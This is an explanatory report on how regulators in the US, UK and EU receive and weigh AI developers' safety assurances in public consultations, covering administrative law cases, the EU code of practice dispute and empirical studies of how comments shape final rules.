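# How regulators should weigh industry assurances in AI safety consultations

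## What regulators are told in AI consultations and what they must do with it

Governments that plan rules for artificial intelligence usually hold a formal consultation first. They publish a draft rule, a list of questions or a policy paper, and anyone may respond. Replies come from developers (the companies that train and release AI models), trade associations, universities, campaign groups and private citizens. Consultation is much older than AI, and the law around it grew out of disputes over cars, cement plants and school closures. AI makes consultation harder because a few firms hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a developer's reply will contain many statements that nobody outside the company has checked.

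A firm gives a regulator an assurance when it says that a product is safe, that a safeguard works, or that a rule is unnecessary or too costly. One submission can contain dozens of assurances. They are worth sorting before weighing, because a claim about a laboratory result and a claim about next year's market can be wrong in different ways.

### Five kinds of assurance

Many proposed AI safety rules depend on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer that finds none has an argument for lighter rules. OpenAI gave this kind of assurance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had run a trial with biology experts and students to see what GPT-4 added to what the internet already offered. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" in information about creating biological threats, and said the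 uplift was too small to be conclusive. But a trial that cannot tell a mild effect from none may also be unable to rule out a larger one.

A government can state the same claim more flatly than the developer did. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US President on information policy, wrote in its report on openly released models that no current model gave more help with such weapons tasks than open sources on the internet, though it warned that future models might. Capability claims can also be warnings. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, told the White House that its newest system showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development.

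Other assurances concern safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from causing or helping with harm. Meta (2024), which had released its Llama 2 model for the public to download, told NTIA on page 3 of its submission that Llama Guard, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, would "increase safety at the system level" when combined with Meta's models. This claim is hard to dispute or use because it includes no rate, baseline or list of harms. On page 16 Meta conceded that a skilled developer with the model's code may remove its built-in guardrails. On page 35 it wrote that it knew of no way to regain control of released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that a determined and well-resourced actor could not overcome. All of these statements can be true, but an official who stops at page 3 will misjudge the safeguards. Meta also thought it "premature to require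 specific measurements and benchmarks", though it urged the government to help develop standard ones.

A third group of assurances describes what happens inside the firm. On 5 December 2023 OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that "prior to releasing any new system we conduct rigorous testing" and seek feedback from external experts. Meta said that more than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2, meaning they had deliberately tried to make it misbehave. That number measures effort, not what the testers found or how much they missed, and Meta itself noted that the testers' expertise limits what red-teaming can catch. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fuller account of process, describing a scorecard for each model's capability and for the risk that remains after mitigation. A model that scores "High" needs safeguards that, in OpenAI's own judgment,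 "sufficiently minimize" the danger.

Claims about what a rule would cost are probably the most familiar to regulators in any field. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that 781 AI-related bills before US state legislatures formed a patchwork that "risks bogging down innovation". A count of bills is a poor measure of cost. Most bills never become law, and the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted in its report on the submissions that some of the 781 put no requirements on private companies. Lehane also asked for relief from state laws on frontier model security and for a federal testing arrangement that firms could join on a "purely voluntary" basis. IBM opposed mandatory third-party audits in its reply to the same consultation, according to *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* in Washington Technology.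 OpenAI went further with the Lords committee, saying it would be "impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

Companies also submit forecasts. Meta told NTIA that openly released models would continue to match, and exceed, the capabilities of closed ones, and that there was no evidence or reason to believe otherwise. The forecast mattered to Meta's argument because restricting open release achieves little if equivalent models will be widely available anyway. Regulators can check that forecast against later models. Anthropic's forecast to the White House, that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", is much harder to disprove because "could" is consistent with almost any outcome.

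### Ways of consulting

What a public body owes the people who write to it depends on the kind of invitation it issued.

The most demanding form of consultation is US notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the agency's supporting documents. The public typically has 30 to 90 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments and publish an explanation with the final rule, which is as binding as a statute. Kochan (2018) notes in *The Commenting Power* that guidance, interim rules and emergency rules are issued without some or all of this procedure.

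A US request for information looks almost the same to outsiders but obliges the agency to do far less. NTIA gave the public 30 days to comment on openly released models and used the replies in a report to the President. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Neither request involved a binding rule, so the government had no duty to answer the comments. Every US submission quoted above replied to a request of this kind, so officials did not have to accept, reject or even mention the developers' best-known assurances to the US government.

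UK government departments consult on policy papers and draft regulations, sometimes because a statute requires it and often because they have promised to or have always done so. The Cabinet Office's Consultation Principles, which have no legal force, ask departments to publish a response within twelve weeks or explain the delay. The courts enforce separate rules on fairness.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models help write the code of practice they can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the first code, and roughly a thousand participants commented on successive versions before the final text came out in July 2025. The Commission and the member states' AI Board must judge whether a code is adequate, but the Act gives participants no right to a reply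 on each point. Developers still have leverage because signing is optional, and Meta declined to sign.

A parliamentary inquiry has more power over the people who give evidence than a consultation usually does, and it owes them less. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, can require people to submit written evidence and can examine witnesses. It owes witnesses no reasoned response, and courts do not review committees' conclusions. Its AI inquiry received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, and on 25 February 2026 it questioned executives from Meta and Microsoft in public. The committee makes no rules, but its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The government then had two months to answer, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on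 AI law* (Rijo, 2026).

### An answer is owed, belief is not

US agencies must respond to "significant" comments, a term with no authoritative definition. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles comments. Staff or contractors split long comments into parts, match each part to the section of the rule it would change, and group similar arguments to answer them together. Contractors may know the rule less well and occasionally assign a passage to the wrong section. Splitting a comment can also easily separate a concession on page 35 from the claim on page 3 that it qualifies. The agency treats a comment as significant if it stays on topic and offers new data or a specific, reasoned argument. If a commenter gives neither evidence nor reasons, the agency can simply state that it disagrees.

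The law requires little of an agency in response to a bare assurance, even from a very large company. It requires a reasoned reply to a detailed one, but as Kochan stresses, the agency need not agree with the commenter or make the change requested. Agencies also have their own motive for replying at length. Love argues, in research cited by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, that agencies acknowledge comments, including many they reject, to build records that will stand up in court.

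Courts check those records. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The US road safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It then scrapped the requirement because carmakers planned to meet it almost entirely with belts that drivers could detach, and the agency no longer expected much benefit. The Supreme Court struck down the reversal because the agency had never explained why it did not require airbags and had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

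An AI regulator must explain why developers' assurances that their models are safe did or did not persuade it to drop a testing requirement. Courts can block a rule when the agency fails to address such comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the agency had probably failed to deal with a problem that commenters had raised.

An agency can meet this standard with imperfect evidence if it admits that the evidence is imperfect. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld a change to media ownership rules although the data on one disputed effect were thin. The Federal Communications Commission had asked the public for better data and received little. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that requires notice and comment, imposes no general duty on agencies to commission their own studies.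 A regulator can thus lawfully decide without testing a developer's claim, provided it reasons openly from the evidence it has.

An agency also may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent back emission limits for new cement plants because the EPA had disclosed the full methods behind its tests only after issuing the rule, too late for the cement makers to criticise them. The same court repeated the point in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), which Kochan quotes, saying that the notice must disclose in detail the agency's thinking and "the data upon which that rule is based". Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in 2008 that the doctrine lacks a basis in the text of the Act, but it remains the court's law.

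If an AI developer offers its internal test results on condition that they stay confidential, the agency may keep confidential business information out of the public docket, but a rule that depends on those results is open to challenge under Portland Cement. Agencies usually address this by publishing a summary detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. The disclosure duty applies only to the agency. The Act does not require commenters to file the data behind their claims, although knowingly false statements to the government can bring penalties.

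British law reaches a similar place without a general statute. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over a council's plans to close and merge schools, the court adopted four requirements that lawyers now call the Gunning principles:

1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for the proposals to allow intelligent consideration and response.
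3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), where a council had consulted on cutting council tax support and misled residents about the alternatives. The fourth requirement, that responses be considered "conscientiously", bears on assurances. Officials must read them attentively and with an open mind, but need not defer to them. A minister who reads a developer's safety claim with care, finds it unsupported and says so has complied. The first requirement guards against the opposite fault, because a department that has privately settled with developers before it asks the public has not consulted.

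### Why the regulator knows less

Even with these duties in place, developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer has its model for weeks or months before anyone else does. It holds the training records, internal test results, usage logs and cases in which a safeguard failed, and it chooses which of these to mention. Regulators depend on that choice even when a firm is forthcoming. Anthropic found the problem it warned about in its own model through internal testing, then confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the US and UK government institutes. Had it stayed quiet, officials might have learned of the problem much later.

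Government testers often need a developer's consent to access its models. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, as the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer. It had tested more than 30 models by then, but developers could still refuse.

Tran and colleagues observe that regulators need technical knowledge that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce, and AI firms also control much of the data and computing power that independent researchers would need to check them. This can lead to what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which a firm gains control over a regulator's decision through the volume and complexity of what it submits. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments on AI produce information capture by themselves.

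Gehrke and Paz estimate that drafting a major EPA rule takes two to three years. A developer can replace its leading model several times in that period, so an assurance that was accurate when the firm filed it may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses by the time the rule takes effect.

Sometimes, though, the firm does not know the truth either. OpenAI called its own biology result inconclusive. Meta wrote that the field lacked consensus on how to measure certain risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems as opaque because it is often unclear why they produce the results they do. Developers are withholding answers to some questions, but nobody has answers to others, and an official cannot tell which applies from a confident statement alone.

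### Company A's submission

The following letter is invented, as are the company that wrote it and the proposal it responds to. A regulator has proposed that an assessor independent of the developer must test each new AI model before release. Company A, a large developer, sends this response.

> We at Company A share the regulator's commitment to safety, but we believe the proposed testing requirement is unnecessary, for three reasons: (a) our safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests; (b) outside testing would delay each release by six months without improving safety; and (c) our own evaluations found no dangerous capability.

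Claim (a) is about a safeguard. Claim (b) combines a cost with a forecast, and either could be right without the other. Claim (c) is about capability, but it depends entirely on a process that only Company A has seen. The company attached no data, test methods or cost estimates to the letter.

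## Who submits comments and what evidence they bring

Company A's letter will sit in a docket with many others, which officials sort into letters from industry, campaign groups, universities and private citizens. The number of letters from each group is a poor guide to industry's influence, whether the totals are lopsided or even. Firms may have done most of their persuading before the docket opened, and the same letters can seem to come mainly from business or mainly from the public, depending on which ones the count excludes.

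### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traced who communicated with the EPA, and when, on 90 air pollution rules issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited the toxic emissions of one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Congress required limits at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12% of existing plants. The agency therefore needed detailed facts about equipment and processes, and the companies held most of them. An AI regulator that wanted to base a testing rule on the best current practice would depend on developers in much the same way.

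The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting the cruder forms of capture, such as gifts and jobs for departing officials. If industry still dominated there, the procedure was a more likely cause than the staff. Law students coded the index of each docket, where the EPA logs letters, calls, meetings and comments, and the part of each final rule where the agency summarises and answers the significant comments.

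| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, per rule | 35 (81% of all comments) | 2.4 (4%) |
| Share of the rules they commented on | 100% | 48% |
| Final rules they alone challenged | 9 | 4 |

The first row matters most. The EPA averaged about four years between its first logged document and a published proposal. During that time, industry's informal contacts outnumbered those of public interest groups by about 120 to one. (Wagner and colleagues write "at least 170 times", but their averages do not support that.) Companies and the EPA exchanged another 86 written communications per rule through formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts.

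One corporate official's team spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose interviews Wagner and colleagues quote. US law generally requires agencies to log such contacts only after the proposal appears, so the EPA did not have to record earlier ones, and the true number is probably higher than the logs show.

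Comments on a typical EPA rule raised about 22 issues that the agency called significant, and it changed the text in response to 13 of them. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that attracted more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

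These figures are less reliable than the counts of contacts. The EPA's summaries rarely name the commenter, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change and public interest groups for every strengthening one. Coders who read the same rule often disagreed, and their reliability score fell to 0.36 on changes that favoured public interest groups, against a target of at least 0.75. The method also could not distinguish an exemption for a whole industry from an extra way of meeting the same limit. Even an impartial agency would make mostly the changes that industry wanted if most of the comments came from industry, and it would make some of those changes because the comments were right.

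Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA asked for more than it wanted, expecting to give ground, because a court reviews each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for a fair overall compromise. Courts ruled on six of the rules, and environmental groups won in five of those cases. Some rules were therefore weaker than the statute allowed, though the groups chose which rules to challenge and presumably chose the worst.

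The EPA revised 63 of the 90 rules at least once after publishing them in final form. It revised those 63 an average of five times each, mostly without a new round of comment. About 13% of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests relief for industry, but the researchers could not establish who had prompted most of them.

Public interest groups did care about toxic air. The EPA wrote 66 of the 90 rules under court-imposed deadlines, and environmental groups presumably brought nearly all of those lawsuits. A deadline suit costs little and usually succeeds, whereas commenting on the chemistry of coke ovens is expensive. The suits may have backfired, since an agency in a hurry relies more on the people who already have the data. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the rules. Public interest groups filed nearly ten comments per rule on those 12, and between one and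 two per rule on the rest.

### How information capture works

Wagner set out the theory of information capture a year before the air toxics study. Information capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. If a company files a long comment with dozens of technical objections, the agency must give a reasoned answer to each significant one, so its staff spend their time on the company's questions. A campaign group with two scientists doesn't have enough staff to learn the subject well enough to reply, so it doesn't comment.

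A group that does not comment on a proposed rule's technical details usually loses its right to sue over them. In *Mossville Environmental Action Now v. EPA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that environmental groups had given up several challenges to an air toxics rule because they had not raised them in written comments. When only a company has commented on the details, only the company can threaten to sue over them, and officials who want the rule to survive have a reason to give way.

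If AI consultations work like this, industry comments should contain more technical material than anyone else's. Tran and colleagues tested a similar prediction and found the opposite.

### Citations in AI comments

They searched the Federal Register for dockets that dealt mainly with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. This gave them 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments. They then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found that such comments seldom contain much substance. They also removed form letters and attached reports and articles, which left 2,664 comments.

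An AI model extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked its output against hand-marked comments, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 means it missed no citations and added no false ones. They sorted the senders into six types and used a statistical model to compare them, holding comment length constant and allowing for differences between dockets and between organisations.

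Businesses formed the largest group, with 709 comments, but that ranking depends on a minimum page length. Private individuals wrote 8,327 of the comments that were excluded for falling below it.

At equal length, business comments had fewer citations than those from any other kind of organisation, though more than those from individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and a university comment of the same length had 2.4 times as many, or nearly ten. Civil society groups had 2.3 times as many as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times.

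Tran and colleagues found that universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the rate businesses did. The paper's text and regression table both give this figure, though one of its charts gives 8.16. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did and more than twice as many government documents. The researchers suspect that firms write about their experience and leave the legal case to their associations, in which case an official who reads only a firm's letter would miss the legal argument.

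Citations don't prove quality, and uncited claims may still be true. This method gives no credit to a developer that describes an unpublished experiment in the body of its letter, although new data may be more useful to a regulator than ten links to news stories. It also gives no credit for a technical report sent as an attachment. Leaving out attachments probably makes little difference, because only 165 submissions had more than one and many of the extras were duplicates. A larger uncertainty is what the linked websites contained, since a link could lead to a detailed safety evaluation or a company blog post and the study classed both as websites.

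Tran and colleagues also did not examine how commenters used their citations, which weakens one of their conclusions. They call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning advisers who widen the range of options open to policymakers, because these groups cite every kind of source. But a campaign group can cite widely and still pick only the sources that favour one policy, so counting citations cannot show whether a group's purpose is to widen the options.

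Self-citation is a more useful signal. The study's hypothesis was that businesses would cite their own work more than others did, as earlier research had found with food companies in public health consultations, but it found no reliable difference between types of sender. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them, the top 5%, made 55% of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

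When businesses cited their own research, 64% of their 117 citations were to preprints, papers posted before other scientists have reviewed them, compared with 39% for universities. The business sample is small, and the study offers the pattern only as something to investigate further. Its discussion also states that businesses refer to their own research most often, but its counts contradict this, with universities at 40% of cited works and businesses at 16%. Preprints were common everywhere, at 42% of all research citations, and officials cannot simply ignore them in a field that moves this quickly.

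The citation figures support Tran and colleagues' doubt that comments alone produce information capture, but a long technical letter can wear down an agency without citing anybody. The study also covers only written comments. In the air toxics rules, the imbalance was greatest in the meetings and calls that came before the comments, so reading the comments would not have revealed it.

### Ten thousand letters to the White House

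The effect of the counting rule is clearest in the consultation on the 2025 AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had an AI model sort all 10,068 published responses by sender and outlook. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded the other 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague.

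On those figures, civil society wrote 97% of the remaining responses. But the category covers everyone outside the technology industry, including private individuals, universities, JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association. It includes both the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants federal law to override state AI laws, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that defends the states' role. Tran and colleagues collected some of their comments from the same federal office that published these responses, so the two studies probably share many comments. Yet business is the largest group in their study, while the technology industry accounts for only 3% of responses in this one.

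People who write to the White House select themselves, so the responses are not "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", as Carvão and colleagues describe them. They single out 463 responses that made no detailed policy proposals but strongly opposed AI, often because the senders regarded training on copyrighted work as theft. Dismissing these letters would be a mistake, because they are the docket's main record of people whom AI has already affected and who have no policy staff.

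A close reading of 45 responses shows that companies in the industry have different interests. Nearly all of them wanted American leadership in AI and little regulation, and many wanted a single federal rule in place of state laws. They disagreed on much else, often in line with what they sell. Meta, which releases models for anyone to download, opposed export controls on them. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, wanted export controls on some models and asked for mandatory testing where there is evidence of critical national security risks. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called the assessments that some states want a "gut punch to startups". Hardly any company discussed discrimination, a central concern of the civil rights groups.

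Agreement among firms with opposed commercial interests is useful evidence for a factual claim, but much weaker evidence for a policy that would benefit them all.

### The dispute over the EU code

Participants in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI argued over who could speak to the people drafting it. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. It was right by headcount, since only a few dozen of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved built models.

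*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl, argued that developers had the advantage. It drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. According to the two groups, developers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. The reported list of these developers included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total.

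The other 350 or so organisations joined large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received minutes of the developer workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

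The campaigners also traced changes in the text. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. A duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems was weakened to "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

The Commission rejected the charge. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet reported for Euronews that its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". His claim about equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the workshops that only developers could attend, which the reply Kroet quotes does not mention.

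There is a fair case for the workshops themselves, since developers must carry out the code and know things about running safety tests that few others do. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require including civil society at all. Withholding the minutes is much harder to defend, since publishing them would have taken the AI Office little effort and let everyone else respond to what the developers had said.

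It is less certain whether the access caused the weaker text. The US government was also pressing the Commission, which had turned towards lighter regulation. The drafters also had reason to keep developers willing to sign, and some of the developers' objections may have been sound.

A second complaint concerned Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants the Commission hired to help run the process. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, that Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several US model developers, and that the policy centre's paying members included large technology companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written responses for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of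 interest but could be a political problem. In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The groups also said the Commission had not responded when they first raised it (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

Other critics made similar accusations, but not all of them are independent evidence. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and cites the campaigners' investigation, for which the council's secretary general was a named source. In an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

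Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports a milder complaint from some participants, who praised the process as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people out. Wagner and colleagues described the same barrier in air pollution regulation, and it can arise even when officials are trying to be fair.

### A checklist for reading a docket

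1. Who is absent? List the groups that the rule would affect before opening the docket, then look for each of them. Write to the missing ones while there is still time to reply, and accept late comments where the law allows. In the air toxics rules 19% of public interest groups' comments arrived late, about twice the share for industry.

2. Who met officials before the proposal? Record every meeting and call, with the date and any draft text that changed hands, and publish the list with the proposal. Include contractors. On some air toxics rules they appear to have talked to interested parties far more than the EPA's own staff did.

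3. Which submissions speak with one voice? Look for identical wording, shared membership and common funding. Read a trade association's letter next to those of its largest members.

4. Which claims rest on the claimant's own work? Mark every source that the sender wrote or paid for, whoever the sender is, and every claim that has no source at all. In Company A's letter, the claims about safeguards and dangerous capabilities rest on the company's own tests, and the six-month delay rests on nothing that it has shown.

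## How often comments change the final rule

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how often comments change US federal rules, and their answers range from "seldom" to "most of the time". Differences between agencies and the industries they regulate explain some of the disagreement, but much of it comes from what each researcher chose to count.

### One rule, several change rates

Suppose the regulator that received Company A's letter had proposed a rule with 12 separate obligations for developers or their assessors. The main one is outside testing before release. The regulator receives 200 comments, each with a single request, and sorts them into five groups by issue.

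| Request | Comments | Decision | Obligations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every test result in full | 150 | Refused | 0 |
| Drop outside testing | 30 | Refused | 0 |
| Define "new model" | 8 | Accepted | 1 |
| Give assessors 60 days instead of 30 | 7 | Accepted | 1 |
| Allow one report for several versions of a model | 5 | Accepted | 1 |

The measured rate of change depends on what the researcher counts. Counting issues gives 60%, because the regulator granted three out of five. Counting comments gives 10%, because only 20 of the 200 commenters got what they asked for. Counting obligations gives 25%, and checking only whether the final rule differs from the proposal gives 100%. The comment rate also depends on which letters the researcher keeps. If the 150 requests to publish results are copies of one campaign letter and the researcher discards them, 20 of the remaining 50 commenters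 succeeded, and the rate rises to 40%.

All five figures are accurate, but they give a definition the same weight as the testing requirement, so an official could read them all and not learn that Company A lost on the point it cared about most.

### Studies that coded rules by hand

Early researchers read a small number of rules closely. Marissa Golden examined 11 rules from three agencies in 1998 and, as Shapiro (2013) recounts in *When Will They Listen?*, concluded that comments seldom led to significant changes, whether or not they came from businesses. Agencies changed their rules mostly when commenters agreed with one another. In 2004 William West found significant changes in 16 of 42 rules but could not tell whether comments had caused them. Judging rules as a whole can miss a small concession worth a great deal to one firm, and 11 rules are too few to rule out a moderate advantage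 for business.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 individual comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the content of final rules but other comments did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters. Most of these rules attracted little public attention, so companies may have faced little opposition.

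Shapiro studied 12 larger rules, each of which an agency expected to have an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. Two research assistants read the preamble to each final rule, the explanation published with the binding text, and listed every issue that the agency said commenters had raised. The agencies agreed with the commenters on 42% of the 708 issues.

Shapiro's abstract slightly overstates the rate at which agencies made changes, giving it as 42%. On 9% of the issues where they agreed, the agencies changed nothing, either because they thought the proposal already dealt with the point or because the law did not allow the change. The actual rate is therefore nearer 38%.

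Agencies were most receptive to requests to clarify the wording, agreeing 54% of the time. They agreed with 41% of requests for lighter regulation and 35% of requests for stricter regulation, a gap small enough to be chance. Only 81 of the 259 agreements were clarifications. The other 178 were substantive, and 95 of those went to people who wanted a stricter rule. In the air toxics rules, by contrast, 83% of changes weakened the text. The difference is most likely due to who took part, since Shapiro's commenters raised 291 issues asking for more regulation and 210 asking for less.

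Agencies accepted legal objections least often, agreeing with 6 of 42 (14%), compared with 29% of economic arguments. Yet their replies averaged 552 words for the legal points they rejected and 207 for other points. Shapiro had expected the threat of a lawsuit to win concessions. He suggests the rate was low because legal comments usually attack the whole rule, and an agency that accepted such an attack would withdraw its proposal, leaving no final rule to study. Many of these commenters were probably preparing for court and did not expect to persuade the agency.

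With 12 rules, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the sample. Agencies agreed on 61% of the issues in the three rules finished under Bush and 34% in the nine finished under Obama. Shapiro also left out four rules, arguably the most prominent of the period, because each had more than 2,500 comments and would have taken too long to code.

### Studies that compare texts by computer

Software can cover far more rules than human coders can, but researchers need a countable sign that the agency listened. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) used wording shared between comments and final rules in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*. They collected all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened US financial regulation after the banking crisis. If a phrase of ten or more words appeared in a comment and in the final rule, but not in the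 proposal, its words counted towards the commenter's success.

Researchers matched 52,672 of the comments to organisations whose wealth they could look up. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and among companies that commented, the wealthier ones shared more wording with the final rule. The pattern was less clear for non-profits. Non-profits with more volunteers had no more success, so wealth was not simply a proxy for the number of people an organisation represents.

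Carpenter and colleagues then examined how wealth might produce success, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third accounts for. The technical and legal content of the letters explained much more of the link than campaign donations and declared lobbying spending, which explained little. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 extra shared words, and every ten additional financial terms with about one.

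This result matters for AI consultations because it suggests that firms gain influence by writing letters an agency can use, which other groups could also do if somebody paid for their lawyers and engineers. But letter length alone could produce part of the link, since longer letters contain more technical terms and have more chances to share a phrase with the final rule. The comparison also includes the preamble, so a company's score rises even when the agency repeats its argument there to reject it.

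Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a commenter and an agency may both have copied from a third source. They checked the highest-scoring letters by hand and found real concessions to the commenters. One letter came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer group, which asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to extend a trading rule from banks to their top employees, and the SEC did. The highest-scoring letter, which a law firm wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce and several companies, enclosed a marked-up copy of the proposed rule, and the SEC adopted several of the edits.

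The paper is still a draft, so its figures may change. An earlier version, Carpenter (2022), also reported that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part.

Two earlier studies of the SEC differ on whether an organisation's resources affect its influence. Ban and You found in 2019 that the resources an organisation put into lobbying appeared to affect whether the SEC named it in a preamble. Rashin examined thousands of comments in 2020 and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure policy changes. They could both be right if resources help an organisation get mentioned more than they help it change the rule.

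Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, measured how much of each proposal remained in the final rule, without examining the comments. A program extracted every sentence that told somebody what they must, must not or may do, and compared 954 proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. It found that 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules contained some 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. Fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations changed from a duty to a permission or the reverse.

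These figures track wording, so a duty that is rewritten heavily enough counts as one obligation lost and another gained. Some of the 13,700 and some of the 6,700 are probably the same duties reworded. Survival rates also varied widely by agency, with 57% of obligations surviving at the Treasury and 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. The data fit that description, but they don't link lost obligations to comments. Agencies also drop duties because the president changes, a court rules against them or they reconsider on their own.

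### Cited is not followed

Agencies cite comments partly for the courts' benefit. Love studied 854 rules and found that about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text, so a company that reports each mention in a preamble as a victory is likely to be wrong about most of them.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Comments that Count*, tried to separate the two. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance, which covers how companies answer to their shareholders, and the 6,621 distinct letters sent about them between 2007 and 2023. Using an AI model and manual checks, they found 49 substantive changes to the rules and 100 that were not substantive. For each substantive change, they checked which letters the SEC cited in discussing it and whether the change went in the direction those commenters wanted.

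One of the rules covered executives who trade their own company's shares under plans fixed in advance. The SEC proposed that they wait 120 days after adopting a plan before trading. Chevron, FedEx and other companies wrote that the wait was too long, while the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and the Council of Institutional Investors supported a long one. The SEC cited both sides and cut the minimum to 90 days. A simple count of citations would credit both sides, but Du and colleagues gave the companies a point and took one from the unions and investors.

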